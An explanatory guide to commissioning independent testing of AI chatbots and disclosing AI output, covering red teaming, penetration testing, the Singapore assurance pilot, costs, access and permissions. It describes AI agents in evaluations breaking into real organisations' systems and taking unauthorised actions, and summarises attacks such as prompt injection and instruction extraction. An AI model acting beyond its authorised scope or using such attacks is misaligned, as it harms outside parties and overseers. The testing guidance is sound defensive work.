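# Independent testing of AI products before release, and telling users what is AI-generated

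## Who builds, deploys and tests an AI product

Independent testing of an AI product means that people who neither built nor run it try it out in a planned way and report what they find. Disclosure means telling users when they are dealing with an AI system or reading something it wrote. Both practices concern organisations that offer AI to the public without developing it themselves, such as an airline with a chatbot on its website or a public office that drafts its letters with AI.

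Such a product usually relies on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies to whatever people type. Airlines rarely train their own model. They buy access to one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which is then the *provider*. EU law uses "provider" more broadly. The airline is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the product into a service people use. Customers use the *application*, which is the model together with the instructions, documents, filters and tools added to it. The application builder, who adds these, may be the airline's own staff or a contractor.

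### The chain behind a chatbot

Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether they can get a refund if the airline moves their flight by four hours. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the components that typically handle such a question. An input filter screens it for abusive or sensitive material. A retrieval component searches the airline's documents for passages that look relevant, such as a page of the refund policy; engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model receives the question, the passages and a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions about tone and subjects to avoid. It writes a reply, and an output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. If the builder has also connected tools,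 the chatbot may then open a refund claim.

Several parties help produce a customer-service chatbot's reply. Neumann and Singh (2026) use this example in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* to argue that each party can generally see and control only what it manages directly.

| Party | Can change | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model, its built-in safeguards, the provider's own standing instructions | Which products the model ends up in, and with what documents |
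| Application builder | System prompt, document search, filters, tools | How the provider trained the model; the provider's instructions |
| Deployer | What the chatbot is for, which policies are in force, whether staff review replies, when it goes live | The provider's side, and sometimes the contractor's settings |
| User | The wording of the question, sometimes stored preferences | Nearly everything except the reply |

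The boundaries between these roles can shift. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government document, notes that a deployer may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the deployer's own examples. The deployer is then doing part of the developer's work.

The layers that users cannot see affect what they get. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models to describe various groups of people, and told each model who the reader was (a Christian, say). They put this information either in the system prompt, where a deployer would put it, or in the user's message. Measured by sentiment, all six models' descriptions were more biased when the information was in the system prompt, a difference that a customer would have no way to notice.

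Organisations that deploy an AI system also often don't know about risks that arose further up the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks come from combining two suppliers' work, so nobody could have seen them before the parts ran together. The product can also change after it is tested. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* (2026) warns that an external model's behaviour can shift quickly, without its being obvious what changed or why. An airline that tests its chatbot in March can be running a noticeably different one in June without having changed anything itself.

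### Why the provider's tests do not cover the application

Most large providers test their models before release, and IMDA advises deployers to consider those results when they estimate how likely problems are. But the provider has never seen the airline's refund policy, so it cannot have tested whether the chatbot gets that policy right. The provider's results may also no longer hold once the model is given documents to read.

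In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models more than 5,000 harmful questions, once with the model on its own and once with five passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with the passages. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, yet Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when given only those sets. In one case, a model turned a document about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of unsafe answers rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with harmless passages.

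In a follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave documents directly to five small open models so that search quality would not affect the results. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the harmful answer. When the documents covered the same topic without containing the harmful answer, three models answered unsafely at about their usual rate or below it, while Qwen stayed clearly above its own. Random documents made all five safer. Harmless documents therefore do not always make models less safe, though a quick reading of the earlier work might suggest they do. Qwen is a particular problem for deployers because it was the third safest of the five without documents but the least safe with relevant ones.

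Both experiments used deliberately harmful questions and models that were smaller or older than the best now on sale. Neither measured how often a chatbot misstates a refund rule, which is probably a more common problem for the airline. But they do show that a provider's safety score does not reliably predict how much a deployer's documents will change a model's safety, or even whether they will make it safer or less safe.

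The other additions can also fail. The document store may contain last year's refund policy. A filter that blocks talk of weapons may turn away a passenger who wants to check in a hunting rifle. If the model writes something wrong, a tool may act on it and make a wrong payment. A system can also fail when none of its parts is broken. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database supplies his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a bought-in classifier labels all of this a mental health crisis, and the system files a formal report.

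Testers therefore work at two levels. *Output testing* checks only the application's final answers. *Component testing* checks the parts inside, such as the document search or a filter. Output testing comes closest to what customers will experience, but it can miss a fault that doesn't affect the answers during the test. An application may give the right answer after retrieving irrelevant documents, as IMDA points out, but it will not do so reliably.

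The provider also cannot settle how much error is too much, because that depends on the use. Making things up does little harm in an application that writes poetry but a great deal in a medical chatbot. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, compares a maker of aerospace parts with a virtual companion on social media. The manufacturer may not worry about hateful content but cannot accept a wrong technical figure, while the companion's operator may tolerate an occasional falsehood but not hateful content. The paper also describes a refund chatbot whose owner might want it to decline any conversation about self-harm, even where its reply would be safe and kind and would pass an off-the-shelf safety test.

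### Kinds of test

"Testing" covers activities that have little in common. The US standards agency NIST recently ran three kinds of testing on the same products in a pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues wrote up. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, including one that planned meals.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions scored by a fixed rule. One of NIST's tests of the meal planner came close to this, using eight set prompts that asked for a Fourth of July barbecue, with variations for a vegetarian, a guest with a nut allergy and a coeliac patient. NIST (2025) calls this "model testing", which is confusing because it tested a whole application. *Red teaming* means probing a system interactively to make it fail, adjusting each attempt based on the last. NIST told its testers to break the meal planner's safeguards, for instance by getting it to put allergens into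 a recipe. In *simulated ordinary use*, which NIST calls field testing, people planned a meal around their own diets and chatted with the planner until they had what they needed.

On a risk scale up to 10, where higher is worse, the meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 under red teaming and 2.80 in ordinary use. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the figures for red teaming and ordinary use mix trained annotators' judgements with the testers' own impressions. Using the annotators' judgements alone, those figures are 3.74 and 3.56, still far below 6.30. Eight prompts are too few to conclude that fixed prompts generally produce higher risk scores than red teaming. But an organisation that ran only one of these tests would have formed a quite different opinion of its product depending on which one it chose.

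*Penetration testing*, a practice from computer security, tests the software around the model more than the words the model produces. CX Today's *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* describes flaws in the cross-Channel rail operator's chatbot that testing its answers about train times would not have revealed. Filters checked each message, and some messages carried a cryptographic signature to show that they had passed, but the server enforced those checks weakly. An attacker could therefore extract the chatbot's instructions, steer its answers and run scripts in the chat window.

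Accounts differ on how serious it was. mldangelo, who works on a red-teaming tool called Promptfoo, argues in *eurostar chatbot analysis* that most of the findings were expected behaviour for a language model, plus one low-severity web bug, because nobody had shown an attacker reaching off-limits data or accounts. Eurostar says the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts, according to City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. If that is right, the weak checks put little at risk at the time, though the same checks would be a more serious problem if they were protecting a booking system.

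An *audit of process* examines the organisation and may not touch the product at all. Singapore's AI Verify framework, for example, is a checklist built on 11 governance principles, and one item recommends regular tests for safety and possible harms. An auditor could confirm from records that the airline runs such tests without typing a question to the chatbot. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, also deals with how an organisation runs its AI work. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) relay a warning from earlier writers that people who mistake a red-teaming exercise for an audit may share less about the weaknesses they know of, which is a practical reason to keep the two apart.

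### Who does the testing

People inside or outside the organisation can run any of these tests. In *first-party* testing, the organisation tests its own product. Goh and colleagues did this at GovTech with two public-facing chatbots that were about to go live. They used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, which they made by applying attack templates to the basic set. The development teams could then fix problems before launch.

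In *commissioned third-party* testing, the deployer arranges for an outsider to test the product. For example, Prism Eval, a firm that specialises in attacks on AI systems, tested Changi Airport's chatbot AskMax as part of a Singapore pilot. AskMax answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit and shops. The airport and the firm chose six kinds of bad behaviour to look for, including misinformation and hate. The firm's software then generated attacks and refined them based on how misleading or unsafe the chatbot's replies were.

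*Uncommissioned* testing happens without any such arrangement. Eurostar had not hired Pen Test Partners, the British security firm that examined its chatbot. The firm reported the flaws through Eurostar's published disclosure channel and went public in December 2025. Before then, the researchers say, Eurostar told them that others might view their conduct as blackmail, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). A deployer has much less say over what uncommissioned testers examine and make public than it would if it had commissioned the test, and it cannot choose the timing.

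### Two things a deployer can disclose

A deployer can label AI-generated text with a line at the top of the chat window or a note under a summary. It can also tell users who tested the product, what they tried and what they found. Testing guides tend to treat publishing this information as optional. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, places publication in the last stage of an exercise, as something a firm might do after acting on the results. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises, most of them by large AI companies, and found no common standard for what to report. The organisers had published specific examples of harmful output in only three.

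A deployer should both label AI output and publish its test results, because neither substitutes for the other. Suppose the airline labels every reply as machine-written but publishes nothing about its tests. The customer with the moved flight knows to be careful, but not whether the chatbot gets refund questions wrong once in a thousand times or once in ten. Now suppose the airline publishes a thorough test report but leaves off the label. The report covers how the chatbot handled a certain set of questions on a certain date, so the customer cannot tell from it whether the message in front of her came from the chatbot or from a clerk with the authority to grant a refund. She would need the label even if the test results were excellent. Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and the tools that grade them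 make mistakes.

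## When outside testing is worth commissioning, and what it takes

Commissioning an outside test takes weeks, and a deployer may reasonably wonder what it would lose by going live without one. A Canadian airline and a Singaporean toymaker learned the consequences of skipping that step after their products had reached customers.

### What a missed fault can cost

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline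 refused to pay.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, as companies must, to ensure that what it told customers was accurate. The airline argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's information, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the website and saw no reason why customers should check one part against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

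This ruling supports only limited conclusions. As Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision, though it is a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. Rivers did not discuss testing either, so we don't know how much would have counted as reasonable care. Still, anyone who had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares and then opened the linked page could have found the mistake in minutes. The sum is small for an airline, but if a hundred travellers had relied on the same answer, similar damages would have totalled about $65,000.

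*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US consumer group PIRG bought and tested four toys with built-in AI chatbots. Companies market such toys for children aged 3 to 12. Some of the four would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth or suggest where to find matches or knives, and one introduced sexual ideas that the researchers had not mentioned. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, received the worst publicity. OpenAI, whose model Kumma used, suspended FoloToy for violating its policies (Michigan Public, 2025).

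FoloToy first promised to withdraw only the bear. It then stopped selling all its products and began a company-wide safety audit, according to *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that Kumma was back on sale by December, and that PIRG found it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kinks. So the company temporarily lost its provider and its sales over faults it could repair in about a month. It may well have done its own testing. PIRG found that some toy companies had put in safeguards, but these varied in quality and sometimes failed completely.

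### The Singapore pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot provides the fullest public record of what commissioned testing involves. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched it in February 2025. It brought together 17 deployers and 16 testing firms, about half of them from Singapore and the rest from eight other jurisdictions. Prism Eval, for example, tested Changi Airport's AskMax. The tester had to be independent of whoever built or deployed the application. It also had to test the application itself, not just the model inside it, and run technical tests instead of reviewing procedures.

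Twelve of the applications served the organisation's own staff and five served customers or citizens. Each deployer began by choosing the risks that mattered most to it. Fifteen of the 17 tests covered inaccurate or incomplete output. Nine covered breaches of rules specific to the use. Standard Chartered, for example, worried that a tool that drafts emails for its wealth managers might break the rules on investment advice. The same number covered unsafe content, which for a customer-service chatbot in Malaysia included anything that might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. Only three covered security, perhaps because so many of the applications were for staff.

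Most testers used a few hundred test cases, although Prism Eval and another firm, Verify AI, ran tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many exercises took 50 to 100 hours of the deployer's and tester's combined time over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Most of the tests were small because the participants spent so much of the time working out what to test and how.

The most common obstacle was finding suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 named as a major challenge. Ready-made benchmarks were little help except for unsafe content, since none covers one company's internal rules. Changi General Hospital had past patient records for testing a tool that summarises medical reports, but the records needed new annotation before they could be used in automated tests. Verify AI, which was testing a road-safety chatbot, used a language model to write questions from the chatbot's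 source document. Problems with access to the application, confidentiality and the availability of the deployer's own experts were less common, with four or five cases each.

The pilot shows that outside testing is feasible for quite different organisations, but it provides much less evidence about whether the testing did any good. Nine of the applications were already in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and only one was still in testing. The organisers chose not to see the results, so we can't tell from the pilot how many serious faults the testers found, how many the deployers fixed, or whether any customer was better off. The participants had volunteered, and some of the testing firms seem to have worked for free, so a paying deployer might need more or fewer hours.

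### What later tests add

A permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed the pilot in July 2025. By May 2026 the two had covered 30 applications in total, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Thirteen newer pairs of deployers and testers presented their work that month. The scheme's rules keep test results confidential, so there is still no count of faults found. But participants must publish a case study, and some case studies describe findings in general terms.

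*MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*, one of the more informative papers, covers a voicebot at Nanyang Technological University's medical school in Singapore that plays a patient so that students can practise taking a medical history and showing empathy. The testing firm, Knovel Engineering, asked it the same 29 clinical questions in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice. The tone made no difference to how the "patient" behaved. That is a serious weakness in a tool meant to teach empathy, and a standard safety test would probably have missed it. When Knovel tested again after the school made changes, the voicebot was better at resisting prompt injection, which is text that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. But the changes had also made it less stable when handling English and Chinese.

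The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) offers a little indirect evidence that deployers find outside testing useful. Changi General Hospital, the IT company NCS and the software firm Fourtitude all took part in 2025 and returned for the next round with a different tester. They presumably thought the first round was worthwhile, although three returning organisations out of 17 isn't many, and public recognition may have been part of the attraction.

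### How much work, and how much money

The most detailed public breakdown of effort is for a hypothetical exercise in a 2024 Ofcom paper. A large social media service, used mostly by children, wants to add a chatbot that can produce text and images. The service uses 10,000 attack prompts to check whether the chatbot will generate content that promotes eating disorders. Twelve people take part: one AI specialist, one specialist in the harm and ten technologists.

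| Stage of Ofcom's fictional exercise | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
| Setting objectives and scope | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the attacks | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |
| **Total** | **143** |

At eight hours a day, Ofcom's example comes to more than 1,100 hours, over ten times the typical effort in the Singapore pilot. It covers only one kind of harm and excludes computing costs and the cost of fixing any problems, but Ofcom assumed this was the service's first exercise and expected later ones to be cheaper. Testing the Nanyang voicebot took more effort than was typical in the pilot but less than in Ofcom's example. Knovel spent 30 days on it because its staff tested many combinations by hand, and the medical school spent about a week on discussions and improvements. Running the attacks takes less than 40% of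 the time in Ofcom's example, so a deployer that budgets only for that part will run out of money before the results are analysed.

Actual prices are harder to find. Ofcom reported in 2024 that no firm disclosed the full cost of a red-teaming exercise, though OpenAI had apparently paid outside experts about $100 an hour to test GPT-4. At that rate, 50 to 100 hours would cost $5,000 to $10,000. This is only a rough guide, because some of those hours are the deployer's own and a testing firm's fee must also cover its software and overheads. In the Sandbox, the deployer and tester negotiate the fee. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) mentions plans to pay part of it, on conditions that include testing in Singapore.

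### When to bring in an outsider

How much testing an application needs depends mainly on how bad its mistakes could be, how many people they could affect, and whether anyone will catch them before they do harm. Whether to use an outside tester depends more on the organisation's own testing skills and on who else needs to be convinced by the results.

The decision to commission outside testing should depend first on how severe the harm from a failure could be. NCS's *Assuring trustworthy AI* compares a careers chatbot that sounds too informal, which is mildly embarrassing, with one that makes up details of a government programme, which could lead somebody to turn down a job. The number of users multiplies the harm, and Ofcom advises putting more resources into testing products with more users and more features.

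Human review reduces the risk only if the reviewer can see the mistake. A wealth manager who reads a draft email can probably spot an improper promise. But a doctor who reads an AI summary of a colonoscopy report can't tell that the number of polyps is wrong without going back to the original, which the summary was meant to save her from reading. In the Singapore pilot, 12 of the 17 applications had a person in the loop, and their deployers still had them tested.

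An organisation may also lack the skill to test for a particular risk. Ofcom considers outside testers especially useful for specialised or high-risk harms, such as terrorism, and for firms without in-house expertise. Even a skilled team tends to miss problems in its own work, as most people do when proofreading their own writing, because it knows how people are supposed to use the product. NCS found independent testers more inclined to look for failures than to confirm that things work as expected, though NCS is not a neutral source because it developed its testing framework with one of those testers.

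Finally, an outside test can be worth paying for, even if the internal team is just as competent, when somebody outside the team has good reason not to take its word. Five of the 17 "deployers" in the pilot were software companies planning to supply their applications to other businesses, whose risk departments would want evidence. A regulator or a sceptical board might want it too.

A deployer should therefore commission an outside test when a mistake could cost people money, health or legal rights and nobody will reliably catch it first. It should also do so when it can't test for an important risk itself, or when others need evidence that it cannot credibly supply. If none of this applies, internal testing is enough. Here is how the rule works for some typical products:

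| Application | Worst likely mistake | Who checks first | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline chatbot answering refund questions | A false promise about money, repeated to many customers | Nobody | Outside test before launch |
| Hospital tool summarising medical reports | A missing or wrong finding | A doctor, who may not reopen the original | Outside test, with the hospital's doctors closely involved |
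| Bank tool drafting emails to clients | Improper investment advice | The manager who sends the email | Internal test, plus an outside one if the regulator or compliance department needs evidence |
| Meeting-notes tool for an office of 20 | A remark attributed to the wrong person | The people who were at the meeting | Internal test |

A deployer can sometimes avoid the expense of outside testing by making the product less ambitious. An airline chatbot that answers every question about bereavement fares with a link to the policy page needs much less testing than one that explains the policy in its own words, because it can't misstate the terms, such as how long customers have to request a refund. Customers may find it less helpful, though.

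### What a small organisation can do

The organisations that most need outside expertise are often the least able to pay for it. Nicolas Miailhe of Prism Eval, quoted by the AI Verify Foundation, complains of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" for those without AI expertise or large security budgets. He is probably right, though he has a commercial interest because he sells testing.

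Useful testing can be simple. Ofcom notes that one person can red team a product by hand for a few kinds of harm. A small council with a housing-benefit chatbot might start with the 30 questions where a wrong answer would hurt residents most. The benefits officer writes down the correct answers. A colleague who did not help build the chatbot then asks each question several times, sometimes as a confused or angry resident would, and records the answers. She can then spend an afternoon trying to get answers the chatbot shouldn't give. She doesn't need to be an expert. When the social media company Snap paid outside hackers to attack its AI features, a member of its safety team was surprised that many of them knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

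Free tools can help with the rest. IMDA's Starter Kit explains how to test for common risks, and its open-source software, Project Moonshot, can run some of the tests. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, may also take over more of the work. Rajah & Tann's *AI Agents Sandbox* describes a Singapore trial in which they reduced the manual effort of testing chatbots but made some errors. If a little money is left, the council could pay a specialist for a day or two to test whatever its staff can't, such as the chatbot's connection to residents' records.

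### Where testing belongs in the schedule

Testers need the complete application. If they start before the builder has loaded the refund policy or switched on the filters, they are testing a different product from the one users will get. But starting in the last week before launch leaves no time to fix what they find. Experts told Ofcom that some firms are so eager to release that they skip the fixes.

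An airline that wants to launch its chatbot on 1 September should choose a tester by early June, while the builder is still at work. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* gives Sandbox participants three months to finish the testing and write it up. If the airline has no contacts in the field, it could start with the testing firms that the foundation has accredited. During June, its refund staff write test questions and correct answers, since missing test data delayed most of the pilot's participants. In early July the builder stops changing the application, and the tester spends two to four weeks on it. That leaves August for repairs and a retest. The retest is necessary because fixing one fault can create another, as the Nanyang voicebot showed.

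The launch date also has to be movable. Ofcom advises firms to keep the option of cancelling a release if the faults are too serious. Cancelling is much harder once the advertising has gone out or the call-centre contracts have ended.

An organisation that cannot wait can release the product to a small group first and have it tested before opening it to everyone. Seven of the pilot's applications were at roughly this stage. Early users also supply real questions, which eases the shortage of test data, but they get an untested product. That may be acceptable for an airline's own staff, who know the refund rules and will notice a wrong answer, but not for small children using a talking toy bear.

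## Agreeing the scope, the access and the permission to test

A deployer that has picked a tester and a date still needs to settle what the tester may do. For example, a clinic may want patients to book, move and cancel appointments through a chatbot on its website. If the clinic only asks a firm to "test the chatbot", the firm may spend three weeks trying to make the chatbot swear and never check whether it books patients with the wrong doctor.

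### What goes into the agreement

The agreement should first specify the version to be tested, including the model release, system prompt, documents, filters and tools. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) warns that findings from a version without its safeguards may be obsolete once developers add them. The clinic should therefore hand over the complete application and leave it unchanged until the test ends. Providers often sell both a fixed release of a model and a name that always points to the newest release, and the clinic should use the fixed release.

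The next part of the scope is which harms and which users to test for. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" At the clinic, one answer is that, with no attacker involved, a patient with chest pain types a vague message and gets a routine appointment nine days away. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the law firm DLA Piper, argues that people using a chatbot as intended are much more likely to trigger harmful replies than a traditional security exercise would assume. Its method begins with a list of the areas of law that apply to the product. A shopping assistant needs questions about consumer protection and product liability, but hardly any about insurance. The clinic can narrow its list in the same way.

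Exclusions protect people and systems that have nothing to do with the test. The clinic might rule out its live appointment diary, its staff's email accounts and anything that belongs to a supplier. The test report should repeat these exclusions, because a reader could otherwise assume the tester had checked the diary and found no problems.

The two sides also need a severity scale. Blair and colleagues score replies from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical), and the lawyers write down why they chose each score. The scores mean little until both sides agree on examples. A missed routine check-up might be a 3, and a stranger reading a patient's appointments a 5. This is much easier to agree on before the results arrive, because afterwards someone may want to lower a fault's score to protect the launch date. For each finding, the tester should record the exact question and reply, the type of harm,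 the score and the reason for it.

Invented patients are enough for most tests of a booking assistant. If the tester needs real records, the agreement should specify which ones, who can open them and when the tester must delete them. The agreement should also require a tester who unexpectedly sees a real patient's details to stop, make no copies and phone a named person at the clinic who has the authority to halt the whole exercise.

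Testers need protection too. Someone who checks how the assistant responds to suicidal patients may have to write dozens of messages as if they were suicidal. The firm should tell its staff about this work beforehand, let them decline it without giving a reason, limit the hours they spend on it each day and offer counselling.

The tester can leave most findings for the report, but should tell the clinic the same day about any fault that exposes patients' records. The agreement should set a date for the retest and include the retest in the fee, or the tester may be busy when the clinic needs it. Before testing begins, both sides should also agree who may publish what, in case the results are embarrassing. A reasonable arrangement lets the tester publish a summary once the clinic has had time to fix the faults, and correct the clinic publicly if it misquotes the results.

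### How much the tester gets to see

A tester can use only the chat window that a patient sees, or can look at almost everything inside the application. More access makes faults easier to find and explain, but it also shows the tester more about the deployer's business and perhaps its customers.

| Access | What it helps a tester find | What the deployer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, such as the chat window | What users will experience, including faults in the web page | Nothing that users can't see |
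| Programming interface (API), through which software sends questions | How often a fault occurs over thousands of attempts | Little, though the tester can collect a great many replies |
| Staging copy, a private duplicate of the application | What happens when the assistant acts, for instance by cancelling the wrong appointment | Unreleased features, and real data if nobody has removed them |
| System instructions | Gaps and contradictions in the instructions, and promising lines of attack | Business rules and the wording of safeguards |
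| Internal traces, which log each step behind a reply | Which part caused a fault | Internal documents, suppliers' settings and possibly patients' messages |

The API must connect to the clinic's application, not just the underlying model. Testing through even the right API misses what happens on the screen, so Ahmad and colleagues treat the product's own interface as the closest match to real use.

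Traces are especially useful for repairs. Suppose the assistant tells a patient that there are no appointments on Thursday when three are free. A tester who sees only the chat window can report only that the reply was wrong. The trace would show whether the diary search found nothing, the model didn't use the search results, or a filter removed the answer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem for outside researchers, who often can't tell whether the model or a separate filter refused a request.

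Keeping the system instructions from the tester may do little to protect them, because attackers may be able to extract them anyway, as the flaws in Eurostar's chatbot showed. Traces are more sensitive because they can contain what patients wrote. The clinic could first give the tester the chat window and the API on a staging copy, to see what an ordinary outsider can do, then share the instructions and traces in the second week. If the staging copy holds only invented patients, the traces won't contain real patients' data.

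Access can also include people. When Anthropic hired METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, to investigate some testing accidents, it let METR see a wide range of records and allowed its own employees to share confidential information. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. On a smaller scale, a clinic could let the tester spend an hour with the receptionists, who know which bookings go wrong.

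### Who can give permission

Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries, so the clinic should authorise the test in writing, naming the testers, the dates and the systems. But it can only authorise tests of what it controls. The model belongs to the provider, the servers to a cloud host and the diary software perhaps to a third company, and each has its own terms.

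Those terms differ. The cybersecurity section of Anthropic's usage policy, in a copy from June 2026, allows security testing on systems that the tester owns or has the owner's authorisation to test, subject to conditions. The clinic's letter would therefore do much to show that the testing is allowed. However, the exemption applies to that section, so it may not cover a tester who tries to get the assistant to give advice on self-harm.

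OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a copy from October 2025, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". It isn't clear whether a test counts as solicited when the deployer has asked for it but OpenAI has not. OpenAI has advised developers to red team their own applications, so the ban is probably aimed at strangers, but a clinic should not rely on that guess. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, in a copy from June 2026, still lists attempts to get around its safeguards among the things OpenAI may prohibit.

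Some deployers reach a model through a reseller, which adds another set of rules. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* requires customers to get approval before testing. OpenRouter warns that customers who test without approval may lose access to particular models or to the whole platform. This can happen even if they have opted out of data retention, because some safety filters examine messages as they pass through.

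Anthropic can slow down, suspend or end a customer's access for breaking its policy, and can block or change the model's replies, according to a clause quoted in *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, a page on the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas. A suspension could take the live assistant down along with the test. Blocking is harder to notice, and if it starts partway through a test, the application will look safer than it is for a patient whose account Anthropic has not flagged.

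Before the test, the clinic should write to the provider and any reseller with the dates, the account and the kinds of message the tester will send, and keep the reply. It should use a separate account for the test, although the provider might still suspend both that account and the clinic's usual one. Cloud hosts commonly forbid tests that flood a server with traffic, because other customers share the machines.

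### The proposal for a safe harbour

Researchers have less protection when nobody has hired them. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that major AI developers make these researchers two promises. A *legal safe harbour* would protect researchers from legal action if they acted in good faith and followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. A *technical safe harbour* would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts qualified, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

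Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or explanation. They argued that fear of suspension made other researchers avoid sensitive topics or delay releasing their findings. The problem was real, but its size is uncertain because much of their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues.

Companies have adopted only parts of the proposal. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, later examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Anthropic has taken a step towards the legal safe harbour by extending its exemption to research within an authorised bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI, by contrast, bans unsolicited testing.

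A deployer can make similar promises about its own application. The clinic could publish a page explaining what outsiders may test and where to report any flaws, and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. The staff who read the reports also need to know about the promise, so that the clinic can avoid a dispute like the one Eurostar had with the researchers who reported its flaws.

### What nobody may generate

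A contract cannot make every test lawful. In most countries, making sexual images of children is a crime even if the purpose is to check a filter. Providers also watch for such material. Anthropic reports it to law enforcement, including when it is AI-generated, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations test AI models for this risk, but an ordinary deployer should assume it has no such authorisation.

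The agreement should therefore exclude any attempt to produce this material. A deployer whose product makes images can ask the provider what specialist testing it has arranged, and take legal advice before going further. If a test accidentally produces an illegal image, the tester should stop testing, avoid copying or forwarding the image, and call the deployer's lawyer at once.

### Keeping the test away from real people

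An assistant that can act may affect people outside the test. Suppose the clinic's staging copy is still connected to the service that sends text messages. The tester cancels 200 invented appointments, and some of the invented phone numbers belong to real people, who receive cancellation texts and think they have missed something important.

Far more serious accidents happened in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude, its model, had to break into fictional companies' computers. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. One fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the instructions set no limits on where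 Claude could look. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs and later discovered a fourth.

In July Anthropic blamed the accidents more on the test set-up than on the models. It partly withdrew that explanation in September, when a closer study found that the models had tended to explain away considerable evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic still believes the accidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A deployer should not rely on a model to detect that the tester has connected it to the wrong systems.

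The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related accident after deliberately giving AI agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, though AISI found no resulting harm. Some of the instructions contained a mistake that led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within the rules. The exercise had no live monitoring of its own, so the alarm came from AISI's general security monitoring.

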